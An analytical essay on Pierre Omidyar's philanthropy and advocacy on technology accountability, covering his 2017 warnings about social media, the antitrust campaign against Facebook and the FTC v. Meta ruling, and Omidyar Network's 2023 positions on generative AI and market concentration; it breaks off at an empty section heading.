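# Pierre Omidyar on tech accountability and concentrated power in AI

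## Pierre Omidyar, his organisations and his 2017 warning about social media

Pierre Omidyar, a software engineer born in Paris in 1967 to Iranian parents and raised in the United States, founded the auction site eBay. He wrote the original code himself and put it online on Labor Day 1995 as AuctionWeb, taking a small fee on each sale. The fees soon exceeded his salary at the software company General Magic, and after nine months he began working on the site full time. eBay went public in September 1998, which made him a billionaire at 31, as Farber (2017) reported in Fortune. He left eBay's board in 2020 and kept the title of director emeritus. Forbes put his fortune at $12.5 billion in August 2026.

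Omidyar funded journalism for years before he wrote about Facebook. In 2010 he started Honolulu Civil Beat, a news site covering public affairs in Hawaii. In the summer of 2013 he looked into buying The Washington Post, but Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos bought it, and Omidyar put his money into a new company, First Look Media. Its first publication, The Intercept, launched in February 2014 with Glenn Greenwald, Laura Poitras and Jeremy Scahill among its journalists. Greenwald had just left the Guardian, where he had been reporting on the surveillance documents that Edward Snowden leaked. In *Pierre Omidyar's Financing of the Facebook "Whistleblower" Campaign Reveals a Great Deal*, Greenwald recalls that The Intercept's founders would take the money only if Omidyar vowed never to interfere in what they published, and that Omidyar readily agreed.

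### The organisations and their money

Most of the views on technology that people attribute to Omidyar come from staff at organisations he funds. The Omidyar Group is the umbrella name for the separate organisations and companies that he and his wife Pam have set up. Omidyar Network, which the couple founded in 2004, makes both charitable grants and for-profit investments and now concentrates on digital technology and AI. Mike Kubzansky ran it from 2018 until March 2026, when Michele Jawando succeeded him. Democracy Fund is a US foundation that began inside Omidyar Network in 2011 and became independent in 2014. In 2018, Luminate also grew out of Omidyar Network, from its work on governance. It is a global foundation that deals with data rights and digital regulation.

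Omidyar Network can both make grants and invest in for-profit companies because it consists of a charitable foundation and a limited liability company. A grant recipient does the agreed work and owes nothing back, while an investment buys a stake in a company in the hope of a financial return as well as a social one. In April 2017, for instance, Omidyar Network pledged $100 million to support investigative journalism and counter misinformation, and Devex reported that the fund would mix company investments with grants over three years. The first grants included $4.5 million for the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, which published the Panama Papers, and $2.9 million for the Latin American Alliance for Civic Technology. Rappler, a news site in the Philippines, is among the investments.

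A third channel is the 501(c)(4) organisation, named after a paragraph of the US tax code. US law limits how much an ordinary charity, a 501(c)(3), can lobby and bars it from backing candidates. A 501(c)(4) can lobby without that limit and take part in election campaigns, as long as campaigning is not its main activity. It does not have to publish its donors, so critics call such giving "dark money". The Omidyar Group has nonetheless published the family's contributions to these organisations for each year from 2019 to 2024.

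### The op-ed of October 2017

In February 2014, before his warning, Omidyar called social media one of the great leaps of human civilisation and praised it for letting networks of individuals challenge power, according to HuffPost's *Weekend Roundup* (2014).

On 9 October 2017 he published an op-ed in The Washington Post with a very different message. The Benton Institute's *Is Social Media a Threat to Democracy?* gives its headline as "6 ways social media has become a direct threat to democracy". Omidyar still granted that the technology brings people together. But in a passage that MediaPost's *Are Social Giants Killing Democracy?* quotes, he wrote that "the monetization and manipulation of information is swiftly tearing us apart" and that groups that wanted to interfere in elections or divide the public had "found generous hosts" in social networks.

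Others shared Omidyar's concern. He sits on the 21st Century Council of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank that had launched a programme on democratic renewal in September 2016. The institute's *The Future of Democracy Project* describes a working group on social media and democracy, chaired by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, that asked how to change the platforms' incentives. The institute names only the chair, so it is unclear whether Omidyar took part.

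The detailed case was in a white paper, *Is Social Media a Threat to Democracy?* (Deb, Donohue and Glaisyer, 2017), by Anamitra Deb and Stacy Donohue, who worked at Omidyar Network, and Tom Glaisyer, who worked at Democracy Fund. Omidyar (2017) presented it as the work of a team from two of his organisations in a short post of the same title on The Omidyar Group's website. The paper is more careful than the op-ed's headline. Deb, Donohue and Glaisyer phrase their title as a question, call their work an initial analysis and introduce the six charges as accusations others have made against the platforms.

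Echo chambers form through a feedback loop. A platform records what a user reads and clicks, then fills the feed with more of the same, which strengthens the user's original preference. Deb and colleagues take their example from the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, who compared two stories from August 2014: the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, after a police officer shot a Black teenager dead, and the ice-bucket challenge, a charity stunt. If few of a user's friends share a story, Facebook's ranking software may treat it as unlikely to spread and place it lower in the feed. In a survey that Deb and colleagues cite, 75% of white Americans had entirely white social networks, so many of them could have missed the news from Ferguson. Deb and colleagues concede that few people read only partisan news, and that readers do some of the sorting themselves, since Americans judge a story on social media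 more by who shared it than by who published it. Their evidence that echo chambers make people more extreme is weak, because it consists largely of survey trends that could have many causes, such as Americans' growing dislike of a child marrying across party lines.

**False information.** The paper distinguishes disinformation, which people spread knowing it is false, from misinformation, which they spread by mistake. False stories in the press are old (Benjamin Franklin used them), but social media made them cheap to distribute and profitable. In Veles, a Macedonian town of 55,000 people, residents had registered at least 100 pro-Trump websites, many full of invented stories, and Google's automated advertising system paid the owners for their traffic. On the eve of the 2016 US election, a review of YouTube found that more than 80% of recommended videos favoured Trump, whether the user had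 searched for "Trump" or "Clinton". These examples are good evidence that false stories circulated and earned money, but the paper has no figures on how many readers believed them or voted differently because of them.

**Popularity taken for legitimacy.** Ranking software lifts whatever users share most, and a reader who finds a claim at the top may assume somebody has checked it. Deb and colleagues extend this criticism to search engines. A 2013 UN Women advertising campaign used Google's autocomplete suggestions, including "Women shouldn't have rights". In a global survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 59% of respondents were inclined to believe a search engine over a human editor. In a footnote, Deb and colleagues leave open whether the platforms' editorial choices are at fault or the design merely responds to readers' preferences and prejudices.

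**Manipulation by leaders and governments.** Politicians and states use paid commenters and bots (automated accounts) to drown out critics and fake support. The strongest source is a 2017 inventory by Samantha Bradshaw and Philip Howard at Oxford, who compared 28 countries. Every authoritarian government among them ran social media campaigns aimed at its own population, and almost every democracy ran campaigns aimed at foreign publics. Other researchers estimated that Chinese government employees post about 448 million comments a year, and that highly automated accounts produced nearly 18% of the Twitter traffic about the 2016 US election. Part of the material on President Duterte of the Philippines comes from Rappler, in which Omidyar Network has a disclosed stake.

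They also notice a trade-off that complicates any remedy, since a platform that fixes one problem may well worsen another. Facebook users choose their community, which shelters them from trolls but sorts them into like-minded groups. Twitter's open design mixes people more and corrects false stories better, but leaves the network exposed to bots and intimidation.

**Data capture and targeted advertising.** Platforms collect enough personal data to infer a user's personality and habits, and advertisers can then send each group a different message. Only the recipients of a "dark ad" see it, so journalists and opponents cannot answer it. The Trump campaign measured responses to between 40,000 and 50,000 variants of its ads every day. In September 2017 Facebook disclosed that a Russian company had used about 470 fake accounts and pages to buy about 3,000 divisive ads for more than $100,000. That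 sum is tiny next to a presidential campaign's budget, but it is more worrying that the ads ran unnoticed from June 2015 to May 2017. Deb and colleagues were sensibly wary of the consultancy Cambridge Analytica, whose influence they thought might be overstated. They also blame targeted advertising for newspapers' loss of revenue. Google and Facebook took 75% of all new online ad spending in 2015.

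**Disruption of the public square.** Anonymity and distance protect abusers as well as whistle-blowers and dissidents. In survey figures reproduced in the paper, 43% of users reported unwanted contact, 17% harassment and 16% hate speech. The paper warns that women and minorities may censor themselves or leave after enough abuse. The gravest case is Myanmar, where a local technology group found that Facebook removed only 10% of the posts the group had reported as hate speech.

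### The business of attention and the remedy

Deb and colleagues summarize the common cause as "capture attention, then monetize it through advertising". A platform charges users nothing and earns money when they look at ads, so it gains from whatever keeps them looking, and personal data lets it charge advertisers more for each view. A false story that keeps readers on the site therefore earns the company money, which it would lose by removing the story. The paper quotes the legal scholar Tim Wu, who observed that Facebook and Twitter lacked a serious financial reason to deal even with millions of fake users.

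The advertising business model explains some of the charges better than others. Echo chambers, profitable falsehoods, popularity rankings and data capture all follow fairly directly from selling attention. State propaganda doesn't, because a government that pays people to post comments has no interest in ad revenue. The business model matters there only because it gives the company little reason to spend money on stopping them. Harassment has as much to do with anonymity and weak complaint procedures as with advertising. The paper qualifies its general claim with "It could be argued", which seems about right.

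Omidyar's request was mild by comparison. Democracy Fund's *Is Social Media a Threat to Democracy?* (2017), Glaisyer's announcement of the white paper, quotes him recalling that online commerce had once needed new regulations and policies, a process he had lived through at eBay. He called on social media companies to "help lead the development and enforcement of clear industry safeguards". The white paper is more specific about what companies could do, such as change their algorithms, fund proper complaint systems, open up dark advertising to scrutiny and give researchers data on how information spreads. It expresses doubt that firms would regulate themselves at the expense of revenue, but also concern that governments acting alone would restrict the public square further.

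Deb and colleagues did not propose breaking up the companies. Omidyar Network turned to antitrust in 2020 with *Unchecked Power*, and support for the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen came later.

### Echo chambers in later experiments

Deb and colleagues said they had found little data on whether showing people their own echo chambers changes minds. Omidyar Network later paid for some of the missing research. In *A New Initiative to Explore the Impact of Social Media on Democracy*, Kubzansky and Drinkwater (2019) announced a two-year programme with the Social Science Research Council on social media's role in elections. Academics and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ran the largest tests in a separate collaboration during the 2020 US election.

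Brendan Nyhan and colleagues published one of them in Nature in 2023. They found that the median Facebook user got about half of their feed content from like-minded sources. They then cut that content by about a third for 23,377 users over three months. These users saw more from the other side and less uncivil language, but their attitudes did not measurably change on any of eight outcomes chosen in advance, including hostility to the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. In a study published in Science the same year, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. People spent much less time on the platforms, which supports the white paper's point about ranking and attention, but they became no less polarised.

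These results are evidence against the strong form of the charge, that the feed itself drives people apart, but they don't quite rule it out. Three months is short compared with a decade of use, and changing some users' feeds cannot show what would happen if everyone's changed, including those of politicians and journalists.

In a more recent experiment, published in Science in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of about 1,250 users of X (formerly Twitter) for ten days during the 2024 campaign, without the company's cooperation. Showing people fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party warmed their feelings towards that party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and showing them more cooled those feelings by a similar amount. The effects were small but came quickly. If feeds do polarise people, hostile posts seem a more likely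 cause than agreeable ones.

### Ethical OS and the Responsible Computer Science Challenge

In 2018 Omidyar Network tried to reach the people who build the products through its new Tech and Society Solutions Lab, led by Paula Goldman. The lab paid for teaching materials on ethics in technology practice at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center. On 7 August, the lab and the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation, released the Ethical Operating System, or Ethical OS (Mondaq, 2018). Jane McGonigal of the Institute for the Future explained that Silicon Valley risked focusing its imagination on past problems instead of preventing future ones.

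Ethical OS is a guide, not software. Explore AI Ethics' *Ethical OS Toolkit* (2018) describes a 78-page slide deck for assessing products that use AI. It contains fourteen scenarios of technology gone wrong, a checklist of eight risk zones and seven strategies for avoiding harm. According to Omidyar Network, nearly 20 companies, schools and startups, Mozilla among them, were already piloting it at the launch. EM360Tech lists the eight zones:

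1. Truth, disinformation and propaganda
2. Addiction and the dopamine economy
3. Economic and asset inequalities
4. Machine ethics and algorithm biases
5. Surveillance state
6. Data control and monetisation
7. Implicit trust and user understanding
8. Hateful and criminal actors

About half of these restate the charges of 2017. Addiction is new, since Deb and colleagues had expressly set aside psychological harm to individuals.

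A startup building a chatbot for lonely people, an example that is not from the toolkit, could use its categories to look for risks. Under truth, the team would ask what happens when the chatbot invents medical advice. Under inequality, it would ask whether only paying users get the safer version, and under bias, whether the chatbot misreads distress in some dialects. The surveillance question is whether the police can demand the record of what users confide, and the data control question is whether the company may use that record to sell ads. Under trust, the team would ask whether users understand that they are not talking to a person. Under criminal actors, it would ask whether fraudsters could use the same software to fake romances.

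Addiction is a difficult zone for a checklist aimed at engineers. If the startup earns more the longer people talk, the engineers can record the danger, but whoever sets the revenue target has to fix it. The white paper had traced the problem to the business model, which the checklist doesn't cover.

There is little evidence of results. HKS Spotlight, a collection of case studies, reports that Juggernaut, an agency that worked with Omidyar Network, trained more than 200 companies to apply the checklist, and that the two were preparing a successor, the Ethical Explorer Pack. The number of companies trained is a measure of reach, not of whether any of them dropped or redesigned a product.

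In October 2018 Omidyar Network, Mozilla, Schmidt Futures and Craig Newmark Philanthropies offered $3.5 million through the Responsible Computer Science Challenge to US academics who would build ethics into undergraduate computer science courses, instead of leaving it to a separate elective. The first round, in April 2019, gave $2.4 million to 17 projects. The grants paid for new course material, but finding out whether it changed students' habits would require following graduates into their jobs and comparing what they built with the work of classmates who never took the courses.

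## The campaign against platform power, 2019 to 2022

Ethics courses and checklists could change how engineers think, but not how much power their employers have. By 2019 Omidyar Network was funding work on the power of technology companies, and it explained why in *Unchecked Power*, a position paper published in February 2020. It listed seven kinds of harm, including disinformation, surveillance, addiction and pressure on competitors, and attributed them to the unchecked power of the largest platforms. It acknowledged that lax regulation and outdated privacy rules were also to blame.

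In this account, platform power comes from data, network effects and market dominance, which reinforce one another. Network effects make a service more useful to each member as others join, so a large network attracts people faster than a small one. Each new member also adds to the personal data that makes the company's advertising valuable. Advertising revenue pays for lobbying and for buying young rivals, which leaves members with fewer alternatives.

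In 2017 Omidyar asked tech companies to lead on safeguards. By 2020 his organisation, Omidyar Network, had given up on self-regulation, reasoning that a company with no competitors or regulators can write its own rules and will write them to stay dominant. It blamed the long delay in regulating on a belief that rules stifle innovation, on lawmakers who didn't understand digital markets, on the companies' lobbying, and on non-profits and academics who had taken the companies' money.

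Omidyar Network didn't think competition would be enough, though. If regulators broke up Facebook without a strict privacy law, the pieces might compete by spying on users more aggressively. A privacy law could entrench the largest firms unless they also had to let rival services connect to theirs. Omidyar Network therefore wanted antitrust action, privacy law, changes to corporate governance and content standards together. This is a sensible answer to the simplest calls for a break-up, but it also weakens the claim that market power is the root of all seven harms, because a smaller Facebook that still sold users' attention to advertisers would have much the same reason to promote whatever kept them watching.

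### The anti-monopoly grantees

Omidyar Network funded groups that could press the case against platform power in Washington. The groups it named included the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopolies; Public Knowledge, a technology policy advocacy group; and Yale's Thurman Arnold Project, led by the economist Fiona Scott Morton. It did not say how much each received. It also supported the American Economic Liberties Project, which Sarah Miller founded in 2020, and the Anti-Monopoly Fund, led by Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes, which started in October 2019 with a combined $10 million from several donors.

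### The Roadmap against Facebook

In June 2020 Scott Morton and David Dinielli, a senior adviser at Omidyar Network, published *Roadmap for an Antitrust Case Against Facebook*. Both had worked in the Justice Department's antitrust division, she as its chief economist. The *Roadmap* described how the government might prove a breach of Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by means other than competing well. They relied on existing evidence rather than an investigation of their own. They took most of their figures from an interim report by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), added evidence from a House of Commons inquiry, and assumed that the US market looked much the same.

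A monopoly exists only within a market, so Scott Morton and Dinielli first had to define one. They based the definition on what people use a service for. People visit Facebook to keep up with friends and family, and Facebook holds a map of those relationships, called a social graph. YouTube is used for entertainment and how-to videos, mostly by strangers. Scott Morton and Dinielli left it out of the market because Facebook's users could not find the same thing there if Facebook got worse.

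Because social networks are free to use, Scott Morton and Dinielli measured market share by time. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp together accounted for 75% of the time that British users spent on social networks in June 2019, followed by Snapchat with 13%. Facebook also earned a return on capital of around 50%, compared with a cost of capital of about 9%. However, the main Facebook app's share had fallen from 80% to 58% in four years, partly because people were moving to other apps. Scott Morton and Dinielli responded that the number of users had not fallen, and that most people on rival networks, including 70% of TikTok's users, still used Facebook too.

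They then explained why such high profits did not attract new competitors. Unlike a Verizon customer, who can phone an AT&T customer, a member of one social network cannot reach friends on another. Once most people have joined the same network, the market "tips", and even a better newcomer has little to offer because few people's friends are there. The serious competition takes place earlier, while several companies are still trying to become the network that everybody joins.

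This is why the Instagram and WhatsApp purchases mattered so much to the argument. Facebook paid $1 billion for Instagram in 2012, days after investors had valued it at $500 million. In 2014 it offered $19 billion for WhatsApp, which had almost no revenue and had reportedly been offered $10 billion by Google. Facebook also owned Onavo, an app that people installed to protect their privacy, and used its data to see which other apps were growing. When Twitter launched the video app Vine in 2013, a Facebook executive proposed blocking its access to Facebook users' friend lists, and Mark Zuckerberg replied, "Yup, go for it." Scott Morton and Dinielli based their case on this pattern of buying promising rivals or cutting them off, and did not assert that any single purchase was illegal.

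The prices are suggestive, but a buyer may also pay a premium because it expects to make a small company grow. The Vine emails are better evidence, since they record a decision to weaken a competitor's product.

The last step was to show that Facebook had harmed users. Antitrust cases usually rely on evidence of higher prices, but Facebook charged users nothing. Scott Morton and Dinielli therefore used a quality-adjusted price, which rises if the money price stays the same while the service gets worse or the company takes more data in exchange. On their account, Facebook won early users by promising not to exploit their data, then tracked them across other websites through its "like" buttons, and openly made data collection a condition of use only after its rivals had left. Users were giving up more than they knew, so an honest rival could not show that it offered better terms.

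Omidyar Network and its grantees promoted the paper immediately. In *How Facebook gained immense power and harmed consumers, competition, and innovation*, Deb and Rossi called on federal and state agencies to adopt the paper's view of Facebook's conduct. Public Knowledge, whose staff had helped with the research, sent the paper to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Justice Department, the House Judiciary Committee and state attorneys general. A published reply, *An Analysis of the "Roadmap for an Antitrust Case Against Facebook"*, objected that the facts offered as proof of market power were equally consistent with vigorous competition through innovation.

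### What the courts decided

The FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, in December 2020. Its case resembled the Roadmap's but was narrower, and never made the alleged deception about privacy part of its monopoly claim. Before trial, Judge James Boasberg removed the claim about cutting off apps such as Vine, largely because the conduct was too old, which left only the claims about the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

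After a six-week trial in the US District Court for the District of Columbia, Meta won *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) on 18 November 2025 (the date given in a summary by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell). Judge Boasberg rejected the FTC's proposed market, which contained only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. He asked whether a single owner of Facebook and Instagram would profit from making them about 5% worse than they would be under competition. If so many people would switch to TikTok that the change would be unprofitable, TikTok belongs in the market.

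The evidence that impressed him most came from an experiment by the economist John List, an expert witness for Meta. List tracked the phones of 6,000 people for four weeks, then offered some of them $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. They cut their use by about two-thirds. List divided each app's share of the freed time by its usual share of people's time, so a ratio above 1 meant people favoured that app as a replacement. For those giving up Instagram, the ratio was 2.7 for TikTok, 2.5 for YouTube, 2.4 for Facebook and 2.1 for Snapchat. The FTC considered Snapchat a true competitor, but it scored lower than TikTok and YouTube, which the FTC wanted to exclude.

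The same pattern appeared outside the laboratory. Nine months after India banned TikTok in 2020, Indians were spending over 60% more time on Facebook, while the weighted average for similar countries had not changed. When TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, Americans used Instagram at least 58% more than on earlier weekends.

This undid Scott Morton and Dinielli's argument in the Roadmap that people who use both TikTok and Meta's apps do not treat one as a substitute for the other. Boasberg pointed out that almost everybody has all of these apps and the companies compete for users' next free ten minutes. With TikTok and YouTube in the market, Meta's share of users' time was about 30%. He thought including YouTube was debatable, but without it Meta's share was still only 54%, too low for a monopoly under earlier cases. The Roadmap's 75% figure had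 also counted WhatsApp, which both sides at trial agreed did not belong in the market.

This evidence could be misleading if Meta had already made its apps as bad as users would tolerate, because many users would then be ready to leave, and their readiness would look like healthy competition. Lawyers call this mistake the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case about DuPont's wrapping film. The FTC raised this objection without success. Boasberg also acknowledged that nothing in the record directly measured how users would respond to a 5% fall in quality. Still, the results all support the same conclusion, and the FTC had no comparable experiment of its own.

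Boasberg accepted the quality-adjusted price as a way to apply antitrust law to free products, but found that Facebook's apps had improved. Access to Reels, the short videos that strangers post, raised time on Instagram by almost 50%. Fewer than 0.01% of European users had paid for versions without ads. Time spent is a doubtful measure of quality, however, because people may spend longer on an app that they find hard to put down, which is what *Unchecked Power* had objected to. Boasberg left open whether the apps would have been better with more competition. He also refused to infer a monopoly from high profits, which can come from good management or successful investments.

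Boasberg did not decide whether buying Instagram and WhatsApp was anticompetitive. The law under which the FTC sued covers only present or imminent violations, so he required proof that Meta has a monopoly now. He acknowledged that apps for keeping up with friends "may have been a market unto themselves" in 2012, 2014 or even 2020. But Americans now spend only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at friends' content. The Roadmap may therefore have described the market fairly when it was written, but its description no longer held by the verdict five years later.

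Tech Policy Press's *Key Excerpts Meta Wins Bout With FTC Over Instagram WhatsApp Deals* calls the ruling arguably the US antitrust movement's most significant setback to date. The Federal Trade Commission appealed in January 2026. It mainly argues that the judge should have assessed whether Meta had a monopoly when the lawsuit was filed, not at the time of the trial, according to Koenig's *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing* (2026). Twenty-eight states, Republican and Democratic, and the District of Columbia support the appeal in the Texas Attorney General's *Brief for Texas et al. as Amici Curiae in Support of Appellant*. Meta responded in August by pointing to the small share of friends' posts in its feeds, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). In October the FTC again asked the court to revive the case, according to MediaPost's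 *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

The cases against Google went better for the campaign. A month before the Facebook paper, Scott Morton and Dinielli (2020) had published a companion, *Roadmap for a Digital Advertising Monopolization Case Against Google*, which also used the CMA's findings to set out a theory of harm in digital advertising. Two federal judges have since found that Google illegally monopolised markets in search and advertising (Bloomberg Government, *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals*). The advertising ruling, in April 2025, concerned the tools that websites use to sell ad space. Google's position in that market was much easier to measure than Facebook's position in its own.

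After the Justice Department won on liability in its search case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta refused in September 2025 to make the company sell its Chrome browser, but he barred exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some data with rivals. Both sides appealed and have asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

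### Frances Haugen and the Twitter purchase

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021. The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on them in September, and she testified to the US Senate on 5 October. Later that month Politico reported that Omidyar's organisations were helping her. Luminate had given $150,000 in 2020 to Whistleblower Aid, the non-profit that represented her, and was handling her press and government relations in Europe. Her chief press adviser in the United States, Bill Burton, ran public affairs for the Center for Humane Technology, which criticises addictive design and also received Omidyar funding.

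These payments and services do not show that Omidyar recruited Haugen, who approached Whistleblower Aid in the spring of 2021, the year after the grant. Luminate's European work supported her more directly, by helping her reach legislators who were then writing rules for online platforms. Haugen told The New York Times that she had accepted help from Omidyar-backed groups only for travel and similar expenses.

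Omidyar's connection to the campaign against Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter is looser. Musk agreed to buy the company in April 2022. In May, Accountable Tech, Media Matters and UltraViolet led a group of organisations that urged advertisers to leave if he relaxed its content rules, and Musk publicly asked who funded them. Free Press and Color Of Change, both on Omidyar Network's 2020 list of grantees, joined a similar appeal to advertisers in November, just after the sale closed. Omidyar Network had described its support for them as a way to change whose voices US policymakers hear. Grants made two years before Musk's bid helped keep these two groups running, but they are not evidence that Omidyar ordered their Twitter campaign or paid for it specifically.

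### The critics and the replies

Greenwald, whose journalism Omidyar had once funded, made the most serious charge in October 2021, when he argued that Haugen's backers wanted to control Facebook's power and decide what people may say online more than they wanted to reduce that power. Some evidence supports this. Haugen told senators that she opposed breaking Facebook up. *Unchecked Power* calls for content standards. Scott Morton and Dinielli set aside Facebook's editorial policies, but they count false political ads and groups for conspiracy theorists as signs of low quality, which implies that a company can improve its product by restricting speech.

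But the same organisations paid for work that would make such control harder. If users could move to another network and still reach their friends, neither a single company nor anyone with influence over it could decide what everybody sees. Haugen's proposals dealt mostly with ranking and transparency, and she warned against relying on the removal of individual posts. Greenwald is right that speech was part of the campaign, but his claim about its real purpose is an inference from Omidyar's politics and choice of grantees.

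The Washington Free Beacon objected to the campaign groups' undisclosed donors. The Omidyar Group has published a list of the family's contributions to 501(c)(4) organisations, which fairly answers the objection for Omidyar's own gifts. But the list doesn't name those organisations' other donors, or show where recipients that make their own grants sent the money.

The Daily Wire complained that people from Omidyar-funded groups had joined the Biden administration, and some had. Lina Khan, who became chair of the FTC in June 2021, had been legal director of the Open Markets Institute. Gene Kimmelman of Public Knowledge, whom the Roadmap thanks for his advice, joined the Justice Department. However, the FTC had already sued Facebook under President Trump, and it continued the case after he returned to office. Facebook argued that Khan had prejudged the matter and should have recused herself,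 but Boasberg rejected that argument in 2022. The appointments show that the grantees' views had gained influence, which was the purpose of the grants, but they don't show that Omidyar directed any official's decision.

Another conflict of interest came to light in July 2020, when David Dayen reported in The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, that Scott Morton was advising Apple and Amazon while she wrote against Facebook and Google. Her biographical note in the Roadmap does not mention this. There is an innocent explanation for her choice of targets, since the CMA's study concentrated on Google and Facebook, but readers should have been told about her work for Apple and Amazon.

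The hardest objection to answer is that a billionaire's money is itself a form of unelected power. Omidyar Network wrote that "all forms of concentrated, unaccountable power must be checked and balanced", and warned that non-profits that depend on technology companies lose their independence. The same could happen to groups that depend on Omidyar. In his defence, the sums were small beside the roughly $20 million that Facebook spent on federal lobbying in 2021, and his grantees had to persuade agencies and judges who were free to refuse, as Boasberg did. That limits what the money can achieve in court, but does much less to limit Omidyar's influence over which critics of the industry can afford to keep working.

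## Omidyar Network's position on generative AI, 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year Omidyar Network was applying its argument about platform power to generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code. It had blamed lawmakers for leaving social media alone until a few companies dominated it, and it wanted rules for generative AI sooner. In September 2023, it set out its position in a short paper with no named author, *Bending Generative AI's Trajectory Toward a Responsible Technology Future*. Mike Kubzansky, then the chief executive, and Michele Jawando, then a senior vice president, made the public statements about it.

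After consulting what it described as hundreds of experts, from AI executives to activists, Omidyar Network opened the paper by warning that "by most accounts" only two to three years remained before models became too sophisticated, and too embedded in society, to audit or inspect. It then gave three principles, on participation, work and regulation.

On participation, Omidyar Network wanted to keep power over AI out of the hands of a few, "whether corporations, governments, or the wealthy", even though a billionaire funds the organisation. Companies would have to involve people from many backgrounds in designing, deploying and monitoring their models, and funders would build the coalitions to represent them. Omidyar Network gave government no specific duty on participation. It also didn't say whether participants could stop a product or only comment on it, so it is unclear how much power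 they would have.

Omidyar Network hoped AI would help people do more without the "wholesale replacement of jobs, industries, or human judgment". It asked companies to share productivity gains with workers as well as shareholders, called for market incentives that widen opportunity, and promised to work on AI's effects on employment. But it didn't say how many lost jobs would count as wholesale, or choose a way to share the gains. Higher wages, taxes on profits and employee shareholdings would benefit different people.

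The principle on regulation is the most concrete. Under it, government and industry would together set up systems to prevent severe harm, establish liability and compensate people injured by AI. Funders would pay for new ways to assess AI's impact and for civil society groups to learn technical auditing. Omidyar Network pointed to nuclear power and biomedicine as complex technologies that governments had managed to regulate. However, it never said whether anyone should be able to keep a dangerous AI model off the market, as a drug regulator can with a dangerous medicine.

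Kubzansky developed these ideas in a 2023 cover essay for Stanford Social Innovation Review. To show that regulation need not stifle innovation, he cited financial technology, which grew quickly inside heavily regulated banking, and the mRNA vaccines against Covid. He was less convincing on transparency. AI developers had argued that they could not easily share how their models reach decisions. Kubzansky dismissed this as not credible because US companies already file financial data in EDGAR, a public database. A company can publish its test results or describe its training data, but explaining why a model gave a particular answer is an unsolved research problem that a filing system doesn't help solve.

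### Workers at the Code conference

Later that month Omidyar Network held a panel on AI and work at Code, an annual conference for technology executives and investors. Omidyar Network (2023) summarised the discussion. One speaker was Amanda Ballantyne, who directs the Technology Institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US trade unions. She compared AI to electricity, which became safer because workers banded together to demand safety rules, and called unions a "countervailing force" against the rush to adopt any new technology. She wanted governments to regulate the problems they already knew about.

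Roy Bahat, head of the investment firm Bloomberg Beta, asked for "cranes not looms". A loom replaces a weaver, while a crane lifts a steel rivet higher than people could, however long they worked. The distinction is more helpful to an inventor than to an employer, who can often use the same software either way. A call centre might give its staff a chatbot that finds answers faster, or give the chatbot to customers and dismiss the staff. Ballantyne's remedy, bargaining power for workers, deals with that choice better than Bahat's.

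Tolga Kurtoglu, an AI executive on Omidyar Network's board, said that very few people, if any, truly understand how generative AI works internally. He still wanted regulation to start immediately, beginning with familiar issues such as privacy and data governance.

### The OpenAI crisis and dependence on large firms

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him, nearly all the staff threatened to follow, and within five days he had his job back. While the outcome was still uncertain, Omidyar Network published *Open AI saga raises important questions about the future of generative AI*. The article focused less on whether Altman deserved to be dismissed than on why so few people had so much control.

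Its answer was that AI start-ups depend completely on a few large technology companies for "cash, cloud, compute, and market distribution". A start-up needs enormous sums to train a model, and it rents the computing power from a cloud company, which may also be one of its main shareholders. It also reaches many of its customers through that company's software. The cloud company profits if the start-up succeeds and can put pressure on it if it becomes a threat. The crisis was good evidence for this. OpenAI's non-profit board had the legal authority to remove Altman, but Microsoft could offer him and his colleagues money and computers elsewhere, and the board could not counter that.

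Vipra and Korinek (2023) explained in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that training a leading model costs a great deal, while serving one more customer costs very little. The average cost therefore keeps falling as a company grows, which pushes the market towards a natural monopoly, where one firm can supply everybody more cheaply than several could. But they expected fierce competition among less advanced models.

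But Vipra and Korinek also suggested that concentration might make AI safer, since a company with no close rival has less reason to rush out a product and can spend more on safety research. This possibility is awkward for Omidyar Network, which treated concentrated power and unsafe AI as parts of the same problem, because reducing concentration could make AI less safe.

Some of the dependence has lasted. Three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026). The shortage of cash has eased for the leading developers, but that does little for a new company trying to catch up. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rival Anthropic was preparing a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion.

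In the November statement, Omidyar Network also asked whether the boards of generative AI companies, and their major investors, should have to publish specific commitments on safety and responsibility, which civil society groups would then audit. This proposal was much tougher than the industry-led safeguards Omidyar had requested in 2017, but it was only a sentence long and did not cover who would pay the auditors, what they could see, or what would happen to a company that failed.

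### The $30 million and the ten-foundation pledge

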